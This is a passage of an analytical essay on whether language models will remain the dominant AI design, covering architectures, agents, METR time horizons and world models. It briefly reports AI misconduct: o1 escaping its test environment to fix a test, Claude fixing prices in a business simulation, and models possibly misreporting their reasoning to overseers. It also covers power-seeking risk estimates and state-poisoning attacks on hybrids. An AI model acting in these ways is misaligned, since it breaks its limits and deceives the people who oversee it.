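OpenAI's behaviour fits this view. The company hesitated to publish its pretraining results because they would show competitors where it stood, and that would hardly matter if pretraining were a solved problem. Raschka also expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pretraining, including unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

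However, the compression argument supports prediction in general more than it supports predicting text. A model that predicts video is also a compressor, and it too has to learn regularities, such as how objects fall. The conclusion that text will stay dominant requires the further premise that text is an unusually rich or easily obtained source of useful regularities. That has been true so far, but it does not follow from the link between prediction and compression.

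### Cheaper parts for the same design

So far, the pressure to cut costs has mostly produced cheaper language models. Three changes to the standard transformer illustrate this.

| Change | What it replaces | What it keeps | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | The feed-forward network in a layer | Attention and next-token prediction | Common in large open-weight models |
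| State-space hybrid | Many of the attention layers | Some attention layers and next-token prediction | Competitive at large scale, but one option among several |
| Text diffusion | Writing one token at a time | Learning from text, and sometimes an existing model's parameters | Experimental |

A standard transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each token draw on other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In its usual form, the output is

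$$y=\sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where x is the layer's representation of the token, S(x) is the set of experts the router chose, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight it receives. The model can store a lot in its full set of parameters while using only a fraction of them at each step.

The chip company Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has 128 such experts in each of these layers and uses six per token, along with two that are always on. Of its 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion, or about 10%, are active at a time. The larger model in the Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a smaller share, 49 billion of 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes two open-weight models of the same type, which build on the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Models with this design are still considered language models.

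State-space models go after attention, which is a more ambitious target. Standard attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. This is a serious problem for agents, whose records of past steps can get very long. A state-space model such as Mamba reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, the hidden state. In simplified form:

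$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

Here x_t is the current token's representation, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. A_t controls how much of the old state survives, B_t what the new token adds, and C_t what the model reads out. Each token takes the same amount of work however long the text is, but a fixed-size state can lose a detail that matters later. Hybrids therefore keep some attention layers. *CHASE* (2026) shows how directly the parts can be swapped. It replaces attention with Mamba-2 in a small transformer, then builds a hybrid by restoring attention in a few layers, keeping the same language-model interface throughout.

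Nvidia has built a much larger hybrid. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that combines Mamba, attention and a mixture of experts. Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens of text and then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much as other developers do. The model generated long outputs 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen-3.5, three other open-weight models, with similar accuracy. These ratios probably overstate the design's advantage somewhat, because Nvidia ran its own model on different software from the rivals, and the models differ in size and in much else besides Mamba.

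Post-training also seems to carry over to hybrids without much trouble. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting a smaller Nvidia hybrid for Welsh and British users by training it on ordinary material such as Welsh conversations, legislation and records of work in a computer terminal.

Hybrids may not replace pure transformers, because attention is becoming more efficient too. DeepSeek kept the transformer but compressed the information that attention stores about earlier text. With a million tokens of context, its larger V4 model uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for stored context. Hybrids also have new weaknesses. *CLASP* (2026) is about defending them against attacks that poison the hidden state, which pure transformers are not vulnerable to. Switching to hybrids can therefore create work for safety researchers even if the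 models still predict text.

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token, add it to the text and then produce the next. A text diffusion model instead starts with a block of random placeholder tokens and improves the whole block over several rounds. It learns to do this by restoring text that the training procedure has corrupted, and it can use the words on both sides of a gap. This is not strictly next-token prediction, but the model still learns by predicting human text.

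*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ant Group and its university partners had scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters by the end of 2025. In June 2026 Google released an open-weight model that works on blocks of 256 tokens, and advertised it as up to four times faster than ordinary generation (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*).

*Mythos阴影里谷歌悄悄发模型，速度暴涨4倍* (一水, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that the speed of diffusion models matters most to people who run a model on their own machine. An autoregressive model has to load its parameters again for every token, and with only one user the chip is idle much of the time while they load. A cloud provider can fill that time by serving many people at once, so it has less to gain from diffusion. The large companies that would have to adopt diffusion for it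 to become standard therefore have the weakest reason to do so.

How Google made the model may matter more than its speed. Google converted Gemma 4, an existing autoregressive model, into a diffusion model rather than training one from scratch. The conversion used less than 10% of the tokens that had gone into the original, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). The converted model can still write one token at a time with only slightly worse results. Someone with a new way to generate text therefore has a strong reason to start with an existing language model and keep what it has learned.

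All three changes are close to what Henderson and Clark call modular innovations, and they show that the design can accept new parts. They are weaker evidence that it could stay dominant against a rival that learned from something other than text, because none of them was such a rival. Converting an existing text model, as Google did with Gemma 4, might also save much less when building a system that could use little of what the model had learned.

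### Which stage of training will matter next

Reinforcement learning is the most important method that developers have added to language models. AlphaGo's successors reached superhuman strength at Go from self-play alone, but the leading laboratories built their general-purpose systems by applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models. DeepSeek, for instance, trains separate specialists from its V4 base model in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, first with supervised examples and then with rewards. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that this model generates. Nvidia does something similar with more than ten specialists.

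This can be read as a victory for language models, but the main weakness in the case for them is that their record of success comes from the whole training process and does not show which stage will produce the next gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining then began to improve again in 2026. Shah and colleagues' claims fit both periods equally well, since computing power, data and better algorithms can go into either stage.

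Pachocki's view also fits both periods. Reinforcement learning may have worked so well after 2023 because the base models already had abilities it could draw out. But even if every system needs to start from a good predictor, improving the predictor further could matter less than further training on rewards. Laboratories could then keep pretraining on text for many years while rewards increasingly determined how the finished systems behaved.

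## The case that agents will grow out of language models

Many people who expect goal-directed systems to become the dominant design think developers will keep the text predictor and build agents around it. The industry would then never have to drop one design and start again with another.

The best-known version of this argument, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), predates large language models. It was a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. In Karnofsky's sense, a tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the answer to a person, while an agent works out the same answer and acts on it. Karnofsky thought tools could be extremely useful and much safer than agents. Branwen expected agents to displace tools because they would be more useful and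 more intelligent.

### Why people would prefer agents

Branwen's economic argument is that a person who has to approve everything becomes the slowest part of the process. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Suppose the person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed 1/h. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program, so even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. A program ten times as fast would make the process 1.8 times as fast, and the overseer would account for 91% of the time that remained. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves.

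People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Branwen allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, and that people might stay with tools if agents were considerably worse.

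Ten years later the economic argument has held up well, at least in software. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it act by itself. The laboratories have since made agents a priority. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because users want agents and making them is good business. The exception to the argument has probably mattered too. Agents are less attractive when a person has to find their mistakes by hand, and they spread early in programming, where a failed test quickly reveals a mistake.

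### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Branwen put more weight on the second argument, that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its actions. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering. If it has enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should therefore beat the tool in those cases and match it in the rest.

Besides moving a robot arm, a network can act by choosing which part of its input to look at, how long to work on a problem, or which examples to learn from next. Choosing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a machine fails above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and an engineer wants to find the limit to within one degree. Random tests would take on the order of a hundred attempts. If the engineer instead repeatedly tests the midpoint of the range that still contains the limit, seven are enough. In simple problems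 like this, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

A system that learns only from people's choices also lacks experience of situations those people never encountered. Go programs trained only on human games could have serious trouble against certain hopeless strategies, because no competent player had used them. A program that plays against itself can come across the positions these strategies produce and learn how to respond.

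Some of Branwen's argument looks prescient. Branwen discussed networks that decide how long to compute, and reasoning models now do something similar. Branwen also used the example of AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and then from self-play. Language models later followed a similar order, with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

But the argument is persuasive partly because it defines action very broadly. Branwen counted attention as an action because the network selects which parts of its input to use. Transformers learn attention through ordinary next-token prediction, without reward or exploration. If attention makes a system an agent, every base model is already one, and the distinction between agents and tools is no longer very useful.

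Branwen also underestimated how much a model could learn from a fixed dataset, writing in the essay that a tool AI "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps" and that more data would mostly give it more of what it already has. GPT-3 and its successors then gained a wide range of abilities from predicting larger collections of text. One reason may be that people had already tried things, made mistakes and written down the results, so a model could learn from their exploration. Branwen later added a note acknowledging how well GPT-3 could imitate agents through prediction alone, and classed imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning.

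The essay's claim that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex has aged better. Developers now divide the work in much the same way. The claim also limits the argument about imitation. Even if the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, it doesn't follow that training an agent from scratch is the cheapest way to get one.

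### Agency from scaffolding and agency from training

A language model can become an agent in two main ways. Developers can put the agency in the scaffolding by writing down a goal, asking the model for a plan, and having ordinary software pass each step back to the model. Or they can train the model on the results of long tasks, so that its parameters come to include a tendency to pursue results. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes this tendency as partly a by-product, since training models to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

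The case for scaffolding over training for results is that people can inspect it. Someone types the goal as a sentence and can change it, and the system writes its plans in ordinary language. The network that writes each step may be opaque, but on its own it may be much less of an agent than the whole system. Training for results reinforces whatever behaviour works, so developers may not know what aim, if any, it has produced.

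People who take this position would still train models to give honest and helpful answers, but would avoid training them on the overall success of long projects. They would also be wary of testing thousands of versions of the scaffolding on one task and keeping the highest scorer, because that could build in an aim that nobody wrote down. Mixing the two routes is also dangerous, because a model that has acquired aims in training could have a reason to misreport its thoughts in the notes that people read.

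The obvious objection is that hand-designed scaffolding may not stay competitive. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that hand-designed structures tend to lose to general methods that use more computing power. If so, a system that developers train as a whole, including its scaffolding, should eventually beat one whose plans have to stay readable. Defenders of scaffolding reply that developers could limit the search for better scaffolding to readable designs, and that the search might even go faster with a language model proposing them.

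So far developers have mostly combined the two. Cursor's rewards, for example, also shape the summaries its model writes for itself within the scaffolding. Those summaries are still text, but training favours the ones that help the task succeed, which aren't necessarily the ones that give a person an accurate account.

### Goals in plain English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the most ambitious claim for the scaffolded route in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town from a 2023 experiment led by Joon Sung Park. Each resident has a backstory and a growing list of observations, both in English. A language model rates the importance of these observations, draws general conclusions from them and plans the resident's next day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and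 spends the day asking for votes, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think agents of this kind avoid much of what makes older reinforcement learning systems hard to control:

- **Rewards that miss the point.** Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. It learned to flip the block over. A language agent can take the instruction in English and has enough common sense to know that flipping is not stacking.
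- **Means that turn into ends.** Researchers trained a system to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful it collected them for their own sake. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop when it has enough.
- **Reasons that nobody can read.** A language agent's plans and beliefs are sentences in a file, so a person or another AI system can check them for signs of danger.

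They then estimate how this changes the risk. They start from a 2021 analysis in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a chain of claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

| Claim, assuming AGI and the claims above it | Carlsmith | With a smaller reduction | With a larger reduction |
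|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than similar AGI that is not | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some systems meet conditions that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 1.9%** | **about 0.05%** |

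The result depends almost entirely on how much Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduce each number. They offer the figures as illustrations, and the same argument can produce a fivefold or a two-hundredfold reduction. The reductions also reflect a judgement that developers will deploy language agents of this kind.

The main objection is that the language model inside the agent might have aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 that writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party while secretly promoting something else. They reply that the model would not know that its words controlled an agent, or how that agent worked. Its parameters also would not change while the agent ran, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. Developers could also have an older model such as GPT-4 check each plan, or keep the older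 model for the reasoning and improve only the memory and tools.

These replies were reasonable for the agents of 2023 but don't apply well to those of 2026. A model that has practised inside its own scaffolding has had ample opportunity to learn how the agent works and that its outputs lead to actions. Developers have also kept replacing the models in these agents with more capable ones. Readable memory and a separate checker are still useful, though a model can write readable notes that don't reveal its actual reasoning.

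Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to struggle with tasks that call for know-how or experiment, which would give companies a reason to invest in reinforcement learning. As a compromise, they suggested confining it to modules for narrow skills, but developers applied it to the language model itself. Stating a goal in plain language also leaves the choice of means open. In the business simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, the goal of maximising profit was readable, and Claude still fixed prices to achieve it.

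### How long a task can an agent complete?

The most widely cited measure of agents' abilities is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve to each agent's results, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

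Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For example, a hypothetical agent with an eight-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success is also uneven across tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

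The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that by November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, had described the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

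The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Long tasks were scarce, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced that January took eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

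A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Improving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. This means some of the early growth probably looked more impressive than it was, and the recent growth, which is all at the longer end, is harder to dismiss.

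The horizons mostly leave out work that a program cannot score. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the project. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests good enough to use, according to Faisal. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects the gap to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm.

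The gap may be very large in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks from their own staff to estimate horizons of roughly 16 and nine minutes at 80% reliability. Estimates for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. This comparison probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the longer estimates were converted from a different index of ability and some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Branwen's exception for agents that are considerably worse could therefore still cover a lot of office work.

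### Freelance projects and everyday use

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to paid work by testing agents on real freelance projects. The score is the share of results that evaluators judge at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

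This is strong evidence against the idea that agents are improving only where a program can mark the answer. But it measures performance on separate projects, and most jobs also involve deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and living with the consequences of earlier choices. A near miss also gets the same score as a useless file, and the score leaves out how much a client would have to spend on finding the failures.

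Neither measure shows how much people use agents. More direct evidence comes from Cursor, which describes software agents coming into wide use within about a year, and from OpenAI and Google, which have enough in-house agent work to measure. Revenue is weaker evidence than it seems, because one subscription often covers both chat and agents. The evidence that agents have become a main way of using AI is good for programming and weaker for other work.

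### Displacement or continuation?

Agents are displacing AI tools that wait for a question, much as Branwen expected, but their design builds on the language model. The agents with the longest time horizons and the 41.3% score are language models with further training and software around them. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the shift to agents is an architectural innovation, which can ruin companies even though it leaves the main component in place.

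Whether agents continue to be built on language models depends on what they need next. One view, close to Pachocki's, is that the large predictive model will keep supplying most of the intelligence, with a fairly thin layer of agency to direct it. Developers would then have no reason to replace the model.

The opposing view is that predicting human text produces roughly human abilities and then helps less. To go further, a system would need longer reasoning through scaffolding, or more training that rewards good results. Critics of this view point out that text also contains things no person could work out unaided, such as the output of computer programs, so a good enough predictor would have to be more capable than the people who wrote the text. Even if they are right, training on results may be faster wherever someone can check the answer. Developers could then shift the balance of training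 from prediction to reward over successive models, without any single release looking like a change of design.

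## The case that a different design will replace language models

Some researchers think that starting from text is a mistake that extra reward training won't make up for. Three of their proposals are detailed enough to examine. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that learn from video how the world changes and then plan by searching through possible actions. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known reinforcement learning researchers, want agents that learn mostly from the results of their actions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, expects someone to work out the human brain's learning algorithm and expects that algorithm to far surpass language models.

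They make many of the same complaints about language models. A language model needs far more data than a child does. Its parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can carry information from one task to the next only through notes. And it learns about physical objects mostly from descriptions of them.

### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022) set out the design in a position paper on machines that could reason and plan over several time scales. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules. The configurator sets up the other five for each task. A perception module estimates the present state of the world. According to VentureBeat, the world model fills in what perception missed, such as an object hidden behind another, and predicts what could happen next. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, where lower is better. Designers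 fix how part of that number is calculated, and a trainable part called the critic estimates future costs. The actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.

In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) calls this an objective-driven architecture. The system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted results cost least, and guardrail objectives add a cost to results the designers want to rule out. In simplified form:

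$$a^*_{1:T}=\arg\min_{a_{1:T}}\Big[C_{\text{task}}(\hat s_{1:T})+\sum_j C_{\text{guard},j}(\hat s_{1:T})\Big]$$

Here a₁, …, a_T are the actions, ŝ₁, …, ŝ_T are the states the world model predicts will follow, and the C terms are the costs.

Most of the published work concerns the world model, and in particular one way of training it, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts video pixel by pixel spends effort on details nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead has an encoder, which turns a piece of video into a long list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, which guesses the representation of a missing piece. The encoder is free to leave out the leaves. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained theirs by minimising

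$$\big\|P_\phi(\Delta_y,E_\theta(x))-\mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\big\|_1$$

where x is a video with patches removed, y is the complete video, Δ_y marks the gaps, E is the encoder and P the predictor. The double bars add up the absolute differences between prediction and target.

If the encoder gave every video the same representation, the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the system takes the target from a slowly changing average of past encoders (the bar over θ), and "sg" stops training from adjusting the target directly. In practice, JEPAs have still been "notoriously fragile", according to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*. Newer versions add a term that forces the representations to spread out.

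*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) tests whether predicting representations helps with planning. It compares the two approaches in a simulation of a point moving in two dimensions, using the same network and changing only the prediction target. The model that predicted representations held up better as the observations got noisier and the plans longer, with the widest gap at 25 planning steps. This supports LeCun's reasoning, but the simulation is far simpler than a real setting such as a kitchen.

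### One planning step

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet. This model could predict missing pieces of video but could not predict the effects of a robot's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, to predict how a robot arm's movements would change what its camera saw. For this they used under 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

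Suppose the arm has to pick up a cup. One step works like this:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, with the cup in the gripper. The encoder turns the photograph into a representation z_g and the current camera image into z_k.
2. The program samples 800 possible movements at random, none longer than about 13 centimetres.
3. For each movement a, the world model predicts the representation that would follow. The program scores the movement by its distance from the goal, $\|P(a;s_k,z_k)-z_g\|_1$, where s_k is the arm's current position.
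4. The program keeps the best movements, samples new ones around them, and repeats this ten times.
5. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

As an invented example, say the goal is ten centimetres to the right and the program tries four movements: five centimetres left, and two, eight and 12 centimetres right. They would leave the arm 15, eight, two and two centimetres from the goal. The last two are the best and their average is ten, so the next round of samples centres on the right answer. (The real system measures distance between representations, which only roughly tracks distance in space.)

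Steps 3 and 4 make the system goal-directed. The encoder and predictor do not rank the places where the cup could end up. A world model by itself is a predictor, and many world models never become part of an agent. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, generates and reconstructs scenes for creative work and simulation. World models can also help train a separate agent. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 433*, describes a world model whose generated data improved a robot controller's ability to follow instructions by 44.7%.

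The cost module and the search make LeCun's system goal-directed, more plainly so than a language model, because it chooses every action for its predicted result. A person can also replace the goal, which is an explicit input. How much of an agent the system is depends on how far ahead it plans. In the main robot comparison, V-JEPA 2 planned one movement ahead.

### What the robots can do

V-JEPA 2 controlled robots in two laboratories that its training data did not include. It picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved the cup to a new place in 80% of trials and the box in 65%. These figures are rough because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. For the moving tasks, people also gave the robot photographs of two intermediate stages. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes for a rival model that generated video. The researchers had to try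 several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

In October 2026 Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled the approach to eight billion parameters and 12 kinds of robot. They found that prediction error fell predictably with training computation C:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and the other letters are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to two billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. This matters because predictable returns did much to persuade companies to pay for large language models. The same curve suggests that the models were close to the lowest error they could reach on the available data, although training them on longer sequences of their own predictions lowered that limit.

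The robot results are mixed. Zholus and colleagues also tested two vision-language-action models, which build on pretrained models of language and images and are trained to output robot movements.

| System | How a person states the goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | One photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
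| π₀-FAST | A sentence | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | A sentence | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The rivals had different training and instructions, so the comparison isn't fair, and their data may rarely use the word "lifting". But on the hardest task, the systems descended from language models did better.

RoboJEPA's largest training run used about 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, used about 200 times as many. Poor results at RoboJEPA's scale are therefore weak evidence against the design. In simulation, no RoboJEPA model could push an object towards a target until training passed roughly 10²² operations, and then all of them began to succeed.

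Planning far ahead is the other obstacle, because small prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows rapidly. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models. The top model predicts over longer time steps and sets subgoals for the one below, and the bottom model chooses the movements. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the top levels kept track of the robot's location but not the positions of its legs, a useful simplification for planning a route. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, using less computation, then fell to 63% with four. Three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. With real robot data, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned paths with a human operator's and left trials on a physical robot for later.

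Search still takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. A language model can produce its next word without such a search.

H-JEPA is one of the first papers to come clearly from AMI Labs, the Paris company LeCun founded after leaving Meta in late 2025. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its first round at $1.03 billion. By August 2026 the company had published theory papers but no product or model weights, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. In September a company vice-president described a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). RoboJEPA, which French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also credits to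 AMI, was developed at Meta with academic partners. Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's senior authors, has since joined AMI.

FutureSearch reports that AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models. This claim is much weaker than LeCun's and fits the evidence to date better.

### AlphaZero and learning without human examples

The best evidence that a system can learn to pursue a goal without any human data is AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It received the rules of chess, Go or shogi and then played against itself. Its network looks at a position s and outputs a probability for each move, P(s,a), and a value v between −1 and 1 for the expected result. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations, and at each position it picks the move that maximises

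$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average value the search has found after move a, N(s,a) is how often it has tried that move, N(s) is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant. The first part favours moves that have gone well, and the second favours promising moves the search has tried less often.

When the game ends with result z, training reduces

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\log P(s,a)$$

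where π(a) is the share of the search's attempts that went to each move. (The full version also has a term that keeps the parameters small.) If the network valued a position at 0.2 and then won, so z = 1, the first part is 0.64, and training raises the value. If the search gave 60% of its attempts to a move that the network had given 20%, training raises that probability too. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

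The second part of AlphaZero's loss has the same form as a language model's loss. Both systems learn by predicting choices, but a language model in pretraining predicts those of people, while AlphaZero predicts those of its own search, which plays slightly better than the network alone. Silver and Sutton object to using human choices as the training target.

In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero beat the leading chess program Stockfish 155 times and lost six, with the rest drawn. In an earlier experiment with Go, DeepMind trained one version of a network on expert games and another only by self-play. The version trained on expert games was better at predicting experts' moves, but within a day the self-play version was beating it.

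AlphaZero is entirely goal-directed, but only in board games. It had advantages that few jobs offer: exact rules, a clear winner and the chance to make millions of quick attempts. It played about 44 million games in its chess training.

### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that progress from training on human data is slowing in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They expect agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short exchanges, and to use their own tools and sensors. Rewards would come from the measured consequences of the agents' actions. For example, a fitness agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination.

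"Welcome to the Era of Experience" rightly points out that an expert who grades a recipe on paper can't reward one that looks wrong but would taste good. Imitating human thought has a similar limit. An agent that had learned to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and it would have needed experiments to find a better explanation.

Sutton went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year, arguing that a language model predicts what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. He doesn't consider next-token prediction a real goal because it isn't aimed at changing anything outside the model. In his view, no action is right or wrong without a goal, so the model has nothing to learn from during ordinary use.

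An agent built to this plan would be more goal-directed than LeCun's, since it would keep adjusting itself to get more reward for as long as it ran. But the essay is less clear about whether it would have to replace language models. One of its main examples, AlphaProof, reflects a shift in training. Its network was pretrained on code and mathematical text, then learned from human proofs before generating and checking millions of its own. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

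Starting from nothing, as AlphaZero did, would be a shift in architecture, but it is hard to do outside games. A system that knows no language and picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of typing a particular ten-token command, so it would in practice never earn its first reward. Pretraining on human text is, among other things, a way around this problem.

Silver left Google DeepMind around the start of 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a learner of this kind, and set out to raise about $1 billion. His best-documented results still come from DeepMind. They include AlphaProof and a 2025 system that discovered its own reinforcement learning rule. That rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games.

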